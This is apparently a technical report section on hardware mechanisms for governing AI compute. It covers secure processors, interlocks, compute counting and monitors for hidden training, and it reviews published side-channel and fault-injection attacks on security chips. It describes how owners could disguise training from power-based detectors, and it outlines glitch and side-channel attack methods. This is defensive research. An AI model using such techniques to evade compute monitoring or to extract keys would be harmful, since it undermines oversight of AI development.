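In *TPM-FAIL*, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2019) timed signatures on TPMs, the security chips that might serve as minimal secure processors. Two of the products signed faster when the secret random number behind a signature was short, because they skipped its leading zeros. One was Intel's firmware TPM, which runs on the Management Engine, and the other was a separate chip from STMicroelectronics. As the previous section explained, partial knowledge of many such numbers can reveal the private key.

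| Product | Attacker's access | Signatures needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Administrator of the machine | 1,248 | 4 minutes |
| Intel | Ordinary user of the machine | 15,042 | 18 minutes |
| Intel | Remote user of a private network server | 44,032 | About 5 hours |
| STMicroelectronics | Administrator of the machine | 39,980 | 80 minutes |

None of these attacks required opening a case. A limit on signatures would have helped a great deal. At one signature a day, collecting 1,248 would take more than three years, and collecting 39,980 would take more than a century. Intel released a fix 284 days after the researchers reported the flaw.

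The STMicroelectronics chip had passed a Common Criteria evaluation, in which an accredited laboratory tests a product against an agreed list of threats. The list for TPMs included timing attacks.

Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, found a more serious leak in the cryptographic library that Infineon supplies with its security chips. To make an ECDSA signature, the chip must divide by a secret random number, and the steps of Infineon's division took different times for different numbers. A few minutes of electromagnetic measurement, followed by about a day of computation, were enough to recover a private key.

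Infineon had foreseen that the division might leak, so it first multiplied the secret number by a random mask. But the mask had only 32 bits, as Roche explains, so a computer could try all 4.3 billion possible values. To fix this, Infineon made the mask as long as the numbers used by the elliptic curve.

The attack worked on the YubiKey 5, a widely used login key. NVD's *CVE-2024-45678* (2024) also lists older versions of the YubiHSM 2, which is closer to a secure processor because it stores keys for other machines. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03 Infineon ECDSA Private Key Recovery* (2024) warns that the flaw may affect the YubiHSM 2's attestations. Most products with the library cannot update it, so they will stay vulnerable until their owners replace them.

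Roche estimates that the flaw survived 14 years and about 80 certification evaluations. The evaluation laboratories can read the source code, so a more likely explanation than secrecy is that they concentrate on known attacks. Roche knew of no earlier side-channel attack on this method of division. If this explanation is right, the later evaluations added little assurance because they probably overlooked the same attacks as the earlier ones.

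Moghimi and colleagues recommend continually updating the evaluation process as researchers discover new attacks. A buyer can also ask how long every random mask is and why that length was chosen. With an open design, outsiders could check this directly. Infineon's code was closed, and much of Roche's project, which took two years with long pauses, was spent reconstructing how it worked.

### Adams Bridge and quantum-resistant signatures

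Outsiders found weaknesses in Adams Bridge much sooner, because its design is public. According to *The 1-Bit Barrier is Universal* (2026), the first version came with Caliptra 2.0 in October 2024 and the second with Caliptra 2.1 a year later.

Karabulut and Azarderakhsh, in *Efficient CPA Attack on Hardware Implementation of ML-DSA*, tested an early version on a reprogrammable chip. Using 10,000 recordings of the chip's power consumption, they recovered some of the numbers that make up the secret key. That version had no side-channel defences, and its documentation claimed none.

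Two of the chip's features made the attack easier. It added no fresh randomness to its signatures, although ML-DSA allows this. It also reset its internal registers to zero before each operation, so the researchers always knew the starting value when they calculated which bits had changed. Clearing registers is normally good practice because it removes leftover secrets. Filling them with random bits would also remove those secrets, without giving an attacker a known starting value.

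The designers then added masking, but only to part of the calculation. Saarinen simulated 11,000 signatures on the May 2025 release and found t values as high as 185. The largest leaks came when the circuit unpacked the secret key, which it did without masking. Saarinen did not recover a key and thought doing so might be difficult, because the circuit moves many bits at once.

*Adams Bridge Accelerator* (Bisheh-Niasar, Karabulut and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to a million recordings confirm the elimination of first-order leakage "in critical datapaths". Its results cover two stages of the calculation, a multiplication and an inverse number-theoretic transform, which turns the product back into ordinary form. They do not cover the unpacking of the key, so they do not answer Saarinen's main finding.

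The transform's protection is also in dispute. The transform has eight layers in ML-DSA, and the designers masked only the first, relying on shuffling for the rest. Iskander and Kirah confirmed from the published design that each layer has only 64 possible orders. They first reported that the masked part passed a simulated t-test, with a highest value of 3.36. After correcting their test inputs, they found that it failed, with values of 5.98 for 1,000 recordings per group and 13.18 for 10,000. Their measurements also included an unmasked layer, which may be the source of the leak.

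They have not recovered a key from Adams Bridge. Under assumptions that favour the defender, they estimate that an attacker would have to search about 2⁶¹ possibilities for ML-DSA, compared with the 2⁸⁸ that the designers' argument implies. That is still a large search, but the estimate excludes attackers who can practise on an identical device, as an accelerator's owner could.

Formal tools can narrow the search for such flaws before manufacture. In *Structural Dependency Analysis for Masked NTT Hardware*, Iskander and Kirah (2026) examined 363 suspicious wires in one Adams Bridge module. Their software proved 198 secure against first-order attacks and left 165 for engineers to review.

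Microsoft's statement that Caliptra 2.1 includes side-channel protection therefore seems accurate only for parts of the ML-DSA circuit. A secure processor that must withstand a hostile owner should mask the secret key from the moment it leaves storage, and an independent team should test complete signatures on finished chips. Requiring both an ECDSA and an ML-DSA signature on each attestation would add some protection, because a forger would have to extract both keys.

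### Forming an encrypted cluster

Link keys decide which accelerators can work together. Petrie and Aarne describe how secure processors could set up these keys at the start of a job:

1. The operator declares a network graph, which lists every device and shows which others it may send data to.
2. Each secure processor reads the graph and lists its own recipients.
3. It looks up their public keys. In one version, it asks an outside governance system, which returns the keys with a signed approval and can limit bandwidth or time. In the other, it uses a table stored on the device.
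4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts its outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with each recipient's public key and sends it to them.
6. Each recipient decrypts the session keys it receives and can check that it has approval to communicate with their senders.
7. It loads the approved keys into the circuit that decrypts its incoming data.

Suppose the graph allows accelerators A, B and C to exchange data, and the owner plugs in a fourth, D. No secure processor sends D a session key, so D cannot read any data it receives. If D sends data, the others reject it because they have no key for D. Some AI networks use switches that do arithmetic on passing data, and these switches need their own secure processors.

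The approval sets the limit that the encryption enforces. A manufacturer's table could list every device ever sold, so in the version without a governance system, the firmware itself must refuse graphs with too many accelerators. The check in step 6 is optional in the report, but a rule on cluster size should require it. The sender should also sign its session key, because encryption with a public key does not show who sent a message. The listed steps do not mention this signature.

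Each device uses one session key for all its recipients, because AI training often sends the same data to many accelerators. If 1,000 accelerators all send data to one another, they need 1,000 session keys, instead of the 999,000 they would need with a separate key for each sender-recipient pair.

The drawback is that every recipient holds the sender's key. If an owner extracts the keys from one secure processor in that cluster, they can read everything the other 999 devices send. They can also forge messages from any of those devices, including receipts for computation, because the same key encrypts and authenticates the data. If the graph allowed each device to receive from only eight others, the same attack would expose eight keys.

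Petrie and Aarne suggest that each device could occasionally use a private key to sign a hash of what it has sent. Recipients could then detect forged messages, though only after the next signature, and the scheme must allow for dropped packets. The signatures would not stop the attacker from reading the data. Changing session keys frequently limits how much data an attacker can decrypt with a stolen one, but an attacker who still controls the device will also receive the new keys.

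If devices always receive session keys encrypted under the same long-term public key, someone who extracts the matching private key years later can decrypt recorded traffic, including any model weights in it. A temporary key pair for each job, signed with the device's permanent key and erased afterwards, would prevent this.

### Keys that belong to one device

Each device needs its own signing key so that extracting one key does not compromise the rest. The table shows how the same principle applies to the other keys in the system.

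| Key | Who should hold it | What one extraction exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation key | One device | Attestations that claim to come from that device |
| Private key for receiving session keys | One device, separate from its attestation key | Session keys sent to that device |
| Key for stored logs and totals | One device | That device's records |
| Session key | One sender and its recipients, for one job at most | Everything the sender transmits with that key |
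| Public keys for checking firmware and licences | Every device | Nothing, but the owner must be unable to replace them |
| Private keys for signing firmware and licences | The authorities and manufacturer, never the devices | Every device that trusts the key |

AMD's microcode check, described earlier, broke the principle behind this table by relying on the same secret key in every processor.

A manufacturer can also undermine unique keys by the way it creates them. If it calculates each device's key from a serial number and one master secret, anyone who steals the master secret can recreate all the keys. If it generates the keys on a factory computer, someone can copy them. The safest approach is for each chip to generate its own secret during manufacture and release only the public key, which the factory then records.

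The EUCLEAK attack requires new measurements for every secret key, even on the same device, so if each device had unique keys, an attacker would have to repeat the measurements for each one. Unique keys also let an authority reject one compromised device without rejecting the others.

Roche notes that login services can sometimes detect a copied key by having the device number its messages, because the numbers eventually clash if the copy and the original are both in use. This works when the rightful user and the thief are different people. But an accelerator's owner could stop using the original and sign only with the copy, so the authority would need inspections to discover that the signatures no longer came from the device.

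## Placing the processor and making it fast enough

The speed a secure processor needs depends mainly on how much data it has to read, and its position determines which data it can access. A licence check takes one signature verification every few weeks, which almost any chip can manage. Following everything an accelerator writes to memory would take a processor that can read terabytes every second.

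The figures below are for Rubin, NVIDIA's leading data-centre GPU in late 2026. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the fast memory stacked beside the main chip. NVLink is NVIDIA's direct connection between accelerators. In current systems, it links all 72 accelerators in a rack.

| What the secure processor reads | Data per second from one Rubin | What this can support |
|---|---|---|
| Signed licences | Almost none | Expiring licences |
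| Power draw, 39,000 readings a second | About 80 kilobytes | Reports on the type of work |
| Traffic through the network cards | 450 gigabytes | Limits that treat each rack as one unit |
| NVLink traffic | 3 terabytes | Limits and running totals for each accelerator |
| Memory traffic | 19.2 terabytes | A complete view of the accelerator's data |

### Four places to put it

| Position | What it observes | How easily an owner could fake the readings | How soon it could be fitted |
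|---|---|---|---|
| On the accelerator die | Potentially everything in the chip | Hardest, because the signals never leave the chip | 1–4 years to reach all leading designs, then years to replace older chips |
| A chiplet beside the die, or part of the memory stack | Memory contents and traffic | Hard, because the connections are short and inside the package | Probably similar, since manufacturers must redesign the package |
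| The network card | Traffic between racks, and memory contents on request | Hard for traffic, easier for memory contents | 2–4 years if integration goes smoothly |
| A plug-in management module | Power use and the state of the board, perhaps memory contents | Easiest, because the main data path bypasses it | Probably soonest, because operators can swap the module |

A secure processor would have the best view of an AI chip's activity from the chip's own die. Petrie and Aarne note that each Nvidia GPU reportedly already has 10 to 40 small processor cores, some of which can access everything in the chip. Using them would require new firmware, which has the drawbacks described earlier. A new block could have a published design, but outsiders would struggle to audit circuits interwoven with the rest of a proprietary chip.

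A chiplet is a small, separate piece of silicon inside the same package as the main chip. The memory stack is an attractive place for one because all leading accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so a single design might work with several brands. Memory makers are already trying to add processing to HBM for other reasons.

Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising component for an outside group to modify. Amazon already fits its own cards to NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, which shows that a large buyer can replace this part. But NVLink traffic doesn't pass through the card, so the 72 accelerators can work together without using it. At its peak 8-bit speed, a Rubin rack performs 1.26 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, or about 10²⁵ in 90 days. Even at 40% of that speed, it could perform about 4 × 10²⁴ in that time. A cap enforced only at the network card would have to treat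 the whole rack as one unit and assume that all its accelerators were working on the same model.

The card could inspect the rack by reading the accelerators' memory over PCIe, the general-purpose connection between components in a server. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might fake these readings, because they pass through several other components. When they wrote in 2025, Nvidia's confidential-computing mode also blocked outside devices from reading this memory, so Nvidia might have to change that mode.

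The management module handles tasks such as starting up a server and monitoring its power. In many new servers it is a standard plug-in board, so operators can replace it without changing the motherboard. That makes it a sensible first place to put a device that only reports on use, especially if the device has its own power sensor. It would be a poor place for a device that enforces a cap on computation, because the module can't read or block the data that accelerators exchange.

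### How an interlock works

An interlock is the only route into and out of the accelerator, so the secure processor can control data there as well as monitor it. Incoming data waits briefly in a buffer while the secure processor checks it against the rules. Outgoing data takes the same route in reverse and leaves encrypted.

The secure processor can leave moving and encrypting the data to fast, simple circuits that it controls, and read only receipts, headers and a random sample of the contents. Petrie and Aarne also describe an easier version in which the processor can read the buffer but other hardware does the encryption.

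This arrangement lets auditors treat the accelerator as a black box. An accelerator multiplying matrices looks much the same whether it is working alone or as part of a run on 50,000 chips. Its traffic with other accelerators reveals the difference, and an interlock can monitor that traffic without relying on anything the accelerator reports about itself.

An interlock is effective only if data has no other route into or out of the server. A modern AI server has NVLink, a fast network to other racks, a slower network for storage and the internet, and a separate management network. An evaluator should trace all of these connections, including those meant only for maintenance. Even slow connections matter, because at 1 gigabyte per second an owner could move a terabyte of model weights around the interlock in 17 minutes.

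### What encryption costs

Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost of encryption by comparing it with the accelerator's own arithmetic. They assume AES-GCM, the method described earlier for fast links. Its strongest version scrambles each block of data in 14 rounds of roughly four operations, or about 50 operations per byte. Authentication adds about half as much again, for a total of 75. The share of computing power is then:

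share = bytes per second × 75 / operations per second

An H100 performs 1.98 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second and exchanges 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink. At 75 operations per byte, encrypting that traffic takes 900 × 10⁹ × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵), or about 3%, of the chip's operations. Petrie and Aarne's formula for PCIe repeats the memory figure by mistake, but the correct rate of 128 gigabytes per second gives the 0.5% they state. The table repeats the calculation for Rubin, using its peak 8-bit speed of 1.75 × 10¹⁶ operations per second.

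| Traffic to encrypt | H100 | Share of H100 | Rubin | Share of Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe (H100) or network (Rubin) | 128 GB/s | 0.5% | 450 GB/s | 0.2% |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 3% | 3,000 GB/s | 1.3% |
| Memory | 3,000 GB/s | 11% | 19,200 GB/s | 8% |

The shares fell because arithmetic speed grew almost ninefold between the two chips, while NVLink traffic grew by a factor of 3.3 and memory traffic by 6.4. The absolute amount of encryption work still rose, and an interlock built for an H100's NVLink traffic would run at less than a third of the speed Rubin needs.

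These percentages are useful for judging scale, but running the encryption on the accelerator's own arithmetic units would be a poor plan. The H100 figure is for integer arithmetic, while the Rubin figure is for floating-point arithmetic, which is no use for AES. Integer speed has also fallen in some newer chips. *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* (Tom's Hardware, 2025) reports that Blackwell Ultra gained speed in a four-bit format by giving up eight-bit integer speed.

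Counting dedicated circuits gives a better idea of the hardware needed. A fully pipelined AES circuit can accept one 16-byte block per clock tick, or 16 gigabytes per second at 1 GHz. Rubin would need about 28 such circuits for its network traffic, 188 for NVLink and 1,200 for memory. The network requirement is modest, and the NVLink requirement is feasible on a large chip. Encrypting memory traffic seems hard to justify, since the secure enclosure already surrounds the memory.

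The added delay can be small. AES-GCM generates a stream of scrambling bits that does not depend on the data, so a circuit can prepare the stream in advance and combine the two as the data arrives. The authentication code takes slightly longer and can follow separately.

If an interlock can't keep up, Petrie and Aarne suggest authenticating only a secret, random sample of the traffic. Every packet carries what looks like an authentication code, but most of the codes are meaningless. If one packet in 200 has a real code, an attacker who alters 1,000 packets has a 0.7% chance of escaping detection, but one who alters ten has a 95% chance. Since a single false receipt could change a training run's total, devices should authenticate every receipt and use sampling only for bulk data. Sampling also leaves most of the data unencrypted.

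### The one-multiprocessor target

Encryption shows where data goes, but not whether an accelerator performed the calculation its owner declared. The secure processor can check this by repeating some of the work. The 2025 target is therefore for it to match one of the 192 main computing units (Nvidia's "streaming multiprocessors") in a Blackwell chip.

The number of multiprocessors varies between chips. Each of the B200's two dies has 80, of which 74 are switched on, giving 148 working multiprocessors in total, according to Chips and Cheese's *Nvidia’s B200*. NVIDIA gives 160 for the full version of the later Blackwell Ultra, and Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors* gives 224 for Rubin. "One multiprocessor" is therefore a poor unit for a contract, which should state operations per second in a named number format.

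A B200 performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations per second. It has 148 multiprocessors, so each performs about 15 trillion. The incorrect count of 192 gives 12 trillion. One Rubin multiprocessor performs about 18 trillion operations per second at the same precision and 78 trillion in eight-bit arithmetic.

A typical root-of-trust core that runs at 100 MHz and completes one operation per tick performs 100 million operations per second, about 100,000 times too few. It would need 260 days to repeat one second of a B200's work. To reach 12 trillion operations per second, a designer would need about 6,000 multiply-and-add units running at 1 GHz, along with enough memory to keep them busy. Auditors could not examine such a chip as thoroughly as a small core, so a processor small enough to audit well is too slow to recheck much of the work by repeating it.

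Splitting the job avoids most of this conflict. A small trusted core would hold the keys, clock and counters, choose what to check and decide whether the accelerator may continue. A larger checker would only do arithmetic. It would have no keys, no outside connection and no power to change the rules, so a flaw could make it give a wrong answer but could not let it sign a false certificate.

The core would still need to test whether the checker was working. It could mix in calculations with known errors, which a working checker would report. Thousands of identical arithmetic units are also easier to compare with a published design than the irregular circuits of a general-purpose processor. Petrie and Aarne make a similar point about FPGAs, reprogrammable chips with a uniform structure, which could serve as the checker where speed matters less.

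### Cheaper ways to check arithmetic

The checker needs to repeat only a random sample of the declared operations. As with inspections, if 1% of declared operations are false, 300 random checks catch at least one with 95% probability, provided that the owner can't predict which operations will be checked. The same 300 checks are enough for a million operations or a billion.

But 1% of a cluster of 10,000 accelerators equals the full-time work of 100 accelerators. Catching an owner who falsifies only 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks, and a regulator has to decide what level of cheating is small enough to ignore.

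Each check can also take much less computation than the original calculation. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that matrix multiplication accounts for more than 90% of the floating-point operations in large language models. Freivalds' test (1977) checks a matrix multiplication without repeating it.

Suppose an accelerator reports that A × B = C. The checker picks a random column r of 0s and 1s, then calculates A × (B × r) and C × r. If C is correct, the two results match. For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the accelerator reports 51 instead of 50.

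- If r is (1, 1), then A × (B × r) is (41, 93) and C × r is (41, 94), which reveals the error.
- If r is (1, 0), both results are (19, 43), because the zero hides the column containing the error.

Each round misses an error at most half the time, so five rounds all miss it at most one time in 32. Monfared and colleagues used five rounds in their GPU experiments.

Freivalds' test takes less work because it multiplies matrices by a single column instead of by each other. A full product of two 8,192-wide matrices takes 2 × 8,192³, or 1.1 trillion operations. One round of the test takes three multiplications of 2 × 8,192² operations each, or about 400 million in total. That is about 1/2,700 of the work, or 1/550 with five rounds. Even the 100 MHz core could run 300 five-round checks in about 100 minutes, which would be fast enough for a quarterly report.

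Moving the data is then harder than doing the arithmetic. At two bytes per number, the three matrices take up 400 megabytes. Copying them over PCIe at 64 gigabytes per second, the H100's rate in one direction, takes about six milliseconds. In that time a Rubin could finish more than 20 further products of the same size and overwrite the originals, so the accelerator must either keep the chosen matrices until they are copied or pause. A six-millisecond pause once a minute would take up only 0.01% of its time.

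The checker also has to allow small mismatches, because accelerators round their results and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. Suppose each entry of C has a rounding error of about 0.001. Multiplying by a random r adds up about 4,096 entries from each row, and the errors in the sum typically reach √4,096 × 0.001, or 0.064. A single false entry would have to be wrong by several times that amount to stand out. The tolerance matters little if the owner skipped the calculation and made up the answer, but it could hide small, deliberate changes. A supplier should measure the rounding errors on real workloads before setting it.

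Neither random checks nor Freivalds' test can find work that the owner never declared. If the declared operations would occupy an accelerator for 14 hours of a day but it drew full power for all 24, the secure processor should flag the other ten hours as unexplained. It therefore needs an independent measure of how busy the accelerator was, as well as a way to check the declarations.

Recording the declarations takes more storage than first estimated. Petrie and Aarne assume ten large operations per second, with one kilobyte to describe each. An accelerator would then produce 78 gigabytes of records in 90 days, but a million accelerators would together produce 10 gigabytes per second, too much for any one device to store. Ten operations per second also looks low, because a Rubin working at its peak 16-bit speed would complete about 3,600 of the 8,192-wide products per second, producing 28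 terabytes of records in 90 days. Training repeats the same steps many times, so these records should compress well, but designers should measure the compression before choosing the memory.

### Adding up a distributed training run

Secure processors can enforce a cap on total computation without keeping the full record, because each needs only a running total. In the example at the start, a processor added receipts for three separate pieces of work. But real accelerators send results back and forth, so simple addition would count some of the work twice.

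Suppose accelerator A does two units of work and sends the result to B, which does one unit and sends its result back. B reports a total of three, which includes A's two. If A adds this total to its own two, it gets five, although the accelerators have done only three units.

Petrie and Aarne solve this by keeping a separate count for each source:

1. Each accelerator restarts, which clears its memory. Its interlock chooses a new session identifier and sets that session's count to zero.
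2. The interlock raises its own count as the accelerator works.
3. It attaches its whole log to any data it sends.
4. A receiving interlock adds any sources that are new to it. For sources it already knows, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

| Event | A's log | B's log |
|---|---|---|
| A does two units of work | A: 2 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2 | A: 2, B: 0 |
| B does one unit of work | A: 2 | A: 2, B: 1 |
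| B sends its result back | A: 2, B: 1 | A: 2, B: 1 |

A already has a count of two for itself, so B's message adds only B's one unit, for a total of three. The same rule prevents double counting when data reaches an accelerator by several routes.

Each entry needs 16 bytes for the identifier and 12 for the count, so a log of one million sources takes about 28 megabytes, which Petrie and Aarne round to 30. They consider this small beside the gigabytes that accelerators exchange, which is true for occasional large transfers but not for frequent ones. If an accelerator sent 1,000 messages per second, the logs would add 30 gigabytes per second, or 13% of the 225 gigabytes per second that Rubin's network connection can carry in each direction. Merging those logs would mean comparing a billion entries per second, ten times as many as the 100 MHz core could handle.

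Counting each 72-accelerator rack as one source would shrink the log to about 14,000 entries, or 0.4 megabytes. The total might be too high if a rack worked on several unrelated models at once, but never too low.

During a long transmission, the accelerator could also keep working after the interlock has sent the log and let the new work influence the rest of the data. Petrie and Aarne would add an allowance for this work to the count in advance and stop the transmission if the accelerator exceeded it. The resulting error doesn't build up, because receivers keep the highest count for each source instead of adding counts together.

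The log is only as accurate as the count of operations on each accelerator. The interlock could take this count from the accelerator's own counters or estimate it from power use. If neither is trustworthy, the interlock can assume that the accelerator always works at full speed. This can never undercount, but if an owner achieves 40% of peak speed, it would record two and a half times the work done. The rule must also specify a number format, because an hour at Rubin's peak training speed is 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations in 16-bit arithmetic and 1.3 × 10²⁰ in four-bit, almost nine times as many.

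### Measured results from monitoring accelerators

Interlocks and distributed logs remain proposals, but researchers have tested simpler ways of finding out what an accelerator is doing. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine measurements that Nvidia GPUs already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, read once per second. The researchers collected about 117 GPU-hours of data from nine GPU models while the GPUs ran training, inference and unrelated work such as cryptocurrency mining. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy.

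Reading these measurements didn't noticeably slow the GPU. By contrast, Rahman and Tajdari note that a rival system reads more detailed counters through a debugging tool, which increases the running time by 1,200–5,300%.

They then tried to disguise training in 20 different ways, retraining the detector after each round. It caught at least 99.6% of the disguised training that used several GPUs, even when it had not trained on that disguise. The hardest cases were on single GPUs, where the evader knew how an earlier version of the detector worked. The detector caught 43–87% of these when it had not trained on the disguise.

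The false alarms would be a problem in practice. The detector flagged about 3% of non-training work as training. If 10,000 accelerators were all running inference, it would raise about 300 false alarms each time it checked them. A regulator would have to look for persistent signs over hours or days, but some harmless workloads might set off the alarm every time.

To tell training from inference by energy use, a monitor would also need to know how much text the accelerator had processed. Rahman and Tajdari argue that the energy use of training can't be hidden, because training takes three times as much energy as inference to process the same amount of text. This is true, but an accelerator running inference can use as much energy as one running training if it processes three times as much text.

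All these results assume that the measurements are genuine, but an owner who controls the software could replace them with a recording of permitted work. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this weakness by clamping a sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. Using five-second recordings, their detector distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on AI models it had not seen. Amodo Design, one of the companies that received flexHEG funding, hosted the GPU.

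The most recognisable part of training was the weight update, when power use briefly falls because the accelerator is mostly moving data in memory and doing little arithmetic. Gargiulo and Kulp took ten million readings per second, but keeping only one in 256, or about 39,000 per second, barely affected the results. Even a small secure processor could handle that rate.

They also tested four ways of disguising training, each time using a detector trained on the other three. The detector caught at least 99% of the training hidden by three of the disguises, but 48–88% of the training hidden by the fourth, which mixed inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a technique that trains a small set of extra weights instead of the whole model. Adding a rule that checked for the brief fall in power raised that figure to at least 98%, but Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule with this disguise in mind,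 so it may do less well against a new one.

The disguises reduced training speed by 28–69%. At 69%, an owner of 10,000 accelerators would get the work of about 3,100. That loss might deter a company, but probably not a determined state. The experiment covered only one GPU and models with up to 21 billion parameters, so the same detector might not work on a full rack.

Monfared and colleagues tried to do without trusted hardware. In one test, they filled 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and had the GPU calculate a result from it at unpredictable times. If a large language model had pushed the data out into the server's slower memory, the answer arrived late. In their trials, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer from slow memory than from fast memory. The test barely slowed a model that fitted in the remaining memory, but it used up most of the GPU's memory, and they did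 not measure how often the test would give a wrong result. It seems best suited to accelerators that an owner claims are idle.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the patterns of training and inference could become harder to separate as the two converge. Reinforcement learning already alternates long periods of generating answers with short updates to the weights, which resembles one of the disguises. For now, power monitoring looks good enough to select accelerators for closer inspection, but too error-prone to be used to stop one automatically.

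### Specifying speed, delay and overload

A supplier's interlock might reach 225 gigabytes per second in each direction with large packets but fall short with small ones, because every packet needs its own nonce, authentication code and decision. At that rate, the interlock must handle 55 million packets per second if each has 4,096 bytes, but 880 million if each has 256. The contract should therefore specify the smallest packet size and require the full rate in both directions at that size, with all checks switched on. If one secure processor serves four accelerators, as Petrie and colleagues allow, it needs four times the capacity.

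The requirement should also be based on the accelerators that will be on sale when the device ships. Rubin's NVLink traffic is more than three times the H100's, so a design that only just keeps up with today's chips will probably be too slow by then.

Rare long delays matter more than the average delay, because accelerators in a training run wait for one another. If each of 10,000 interlocks independently has a one in 10,000 chance of a long delay during any training step, 63% of steps will have at least one long delay. A specification should therefore limit the delay for, say, 99.9999% of packets as well as the typical delay.

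A delay that is negligible in training can slow inference noticeably. If the interlocks add four microseconds to each exchange and a calculation needs 200 exchanges in sequence, the total delay is 0.8 milliseconds. That is 0.08% of a one-second training step but 8% of the ten milliseconds a model might take to produce one word, so buyers should test both training and inference.

Every processor will sometimes fall behind, and an owner may overload it deliberately if that makes it skip checks. How the processor should respond depends on the rule it is checking.

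| Rule | Response to overload |
|---|---|
| Reporting past use | Let the work continue, and sign a record of when the gap began and ended |
| Capping training computation | Hold the data back; if the count is lost, assume full speed for the missing time |
| Limiting cluster size | Hold the data back, and never send it unencrypted |
| Expiring licence | Continue, because licence checks should have reserved capacity |

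At 1.5 terabytes per second, NVLink's rate in one direction, a 16-megabyte buffer fills in 11 microseconds, or about 1,100 clock cycles of a 100 MHz core. The interlock therefore needs a hardware circuit that signals the sender to pause before the buffer is full, without waiting for software.

A secure processor that crashes will stop its accelerator under most of these rules, so its reliability affects the whole cluster. Petrie and Aarne cite a Meta training run on 16,000 H100s that was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or almost nine times a day. If each accelerator had a secure processor that failed once every ten years, those processors would add more than four interruptions a day. The supplier should state the expected failure rate and restart time, and show that the device resumes with its totals intact after a crash under full load.

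## Resisting glitches, probing and opened enclosures

An owner who finds no flaw in the secure processor's software can still attack the chip physically, because it sits in the owner's building. The cheapest method is often fault injection, in which a dip in the supply voltage, an electromagnetic pulse or a flash of laser light can make the chip skip an instruction or misread a value and then continue running normally.

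In the most common attack, as Petrie and Aarne describe it, the attacker replaces the firmware and causes a voltage glitch during the signature check at start-up, so that an unprotected chip accepts a bad signature. The attacker does not have to break any cryptography and can restart the chip after each failure until one attempt succeeds.

### Countermeasures and their costs

Voltage and clock sensors halt the chip when its power supply or clock leaves the normal range. They take up little space, but their sensitivity is hard to set. A very sensitive sensor may react to electrical noise from a nearby accelerator drawing a kilowatt, while a less sensitive one misses short glitches. A laser or a small electromagnetic coil can disturb one part of the chip without affecting sensors elsewhere on it.

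Repeating a check adds only a little time to start-up. Suppose a glitch has a one in 1,000 chance of defeating a check and the attacker can try once a second. The attacker will defeat a single check in about 17 minutes on average. If the attacker has to defeat two independent checks in the same start, the chance falls to one in a million and the average time rises to 12 days. However, identical checks are rarely independent. If an attacker who has defeated the first has a one in ten chance of defeating the second, the average time is under three hours. The second check should therefore use different code or different circuits.

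Encoding the result of the check protects it from faults. If the chip stores "accept" or "reject" as a single bit, one flipped bit reverses the decision. The chip can instead use two 32-bit patterns that differ in every position and halt on any other pattern, so that a fault has to change all 32 bits to reverse the decision. This takes a few extra instructions and a little memory.

Random delays make the check harder to glitch, because the attacker no longer knows when it will happen. They slow startup slightly and need a source of randomness. They are much less useful if the chip's power use reveals when the delay ends.

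Running duplicate cores in lockstep and comparing their results at least doubles the core's circuitry, but the addition is small compared with an accelerator. If both cores read from the same memory, however, a fault there gives them the same wrong value. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and following the majority. The system could then survive one failure, though they warn that a single compromised processor might make sabotage easier.

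A secure processor can also limit the number of attempts. It could record each start before checking the signature, and wait for an inspector after 100 failures. Anyone who could cause failures deliberately could then disable the accelerator, so the limit should not be too low.

### A public test of these defences

The RP2350 is a microcontroller (a small computer on a single chip) that costs about a dollar. Raspberry Pi designed it with secure boot, glitch detectors, random delays and a coprocessor for redundant checks. In August 2024 the company offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from the chip's one-time programmable memory within a month.

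Nobody succeeded in time, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports four valid entries, each awarded the full $20,000. Hextree, a security firm the company had hired to test the chip, found a further weakness.

| Method | What failed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Power fault in the one-time memory | The memory kept returning the last value it had read, a test word meant to reveal such faults. Read as a setting, that word turned debugging on | New circuitry around the memory |
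| Voltage glitch | The code that accepted a restart command had protection, but the code that carried it out trusted its inputs | New boot code |
| Laser | One fault made the chip check validly signed data instead of the code it was about to run | New boot code |
| Electromagnetic pulses (Hextree) | Two faults stopped the chip from locking part of its memory | New boot code |
| Focused ion beam, a tool for imaging and cutting chips | Researchers could see the combined value of each pair of neighbouring bits | No hardware fix; advice on storing secrets differently |

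In three of these cases, the attack got round the chip's defence against faults. The test word was a sensible idea, but its value was unlucky, and the restart code was protected in only one of the two places that needed it. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), the participants' own account, concludes that fault injection remained possible despite the dedicated countermeasures.

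Raspberry Pi lowered its estimates of how well the glitch detectors work, how hard it is to inject several faults reliably, and how much a laser attack costs. Hextree had found that the detectors, at their highest setting, caught many voltage glitches but missed enough to make an attack feasible. Electromagnetic pulses did not trigger the detectors, and side-channel measurements could reveal the random delays.

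Raspberry Pi released a corrected version, A4, about a year after the chip's launch. According to the company's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*, A4 fixed every weakness in the table except the readable memory. By then, the company had sold more than half a million boards with the chip. Owners of the original version can block two of the attacks by turning off features, but only a new chip protects against the power fault and the laser attack.

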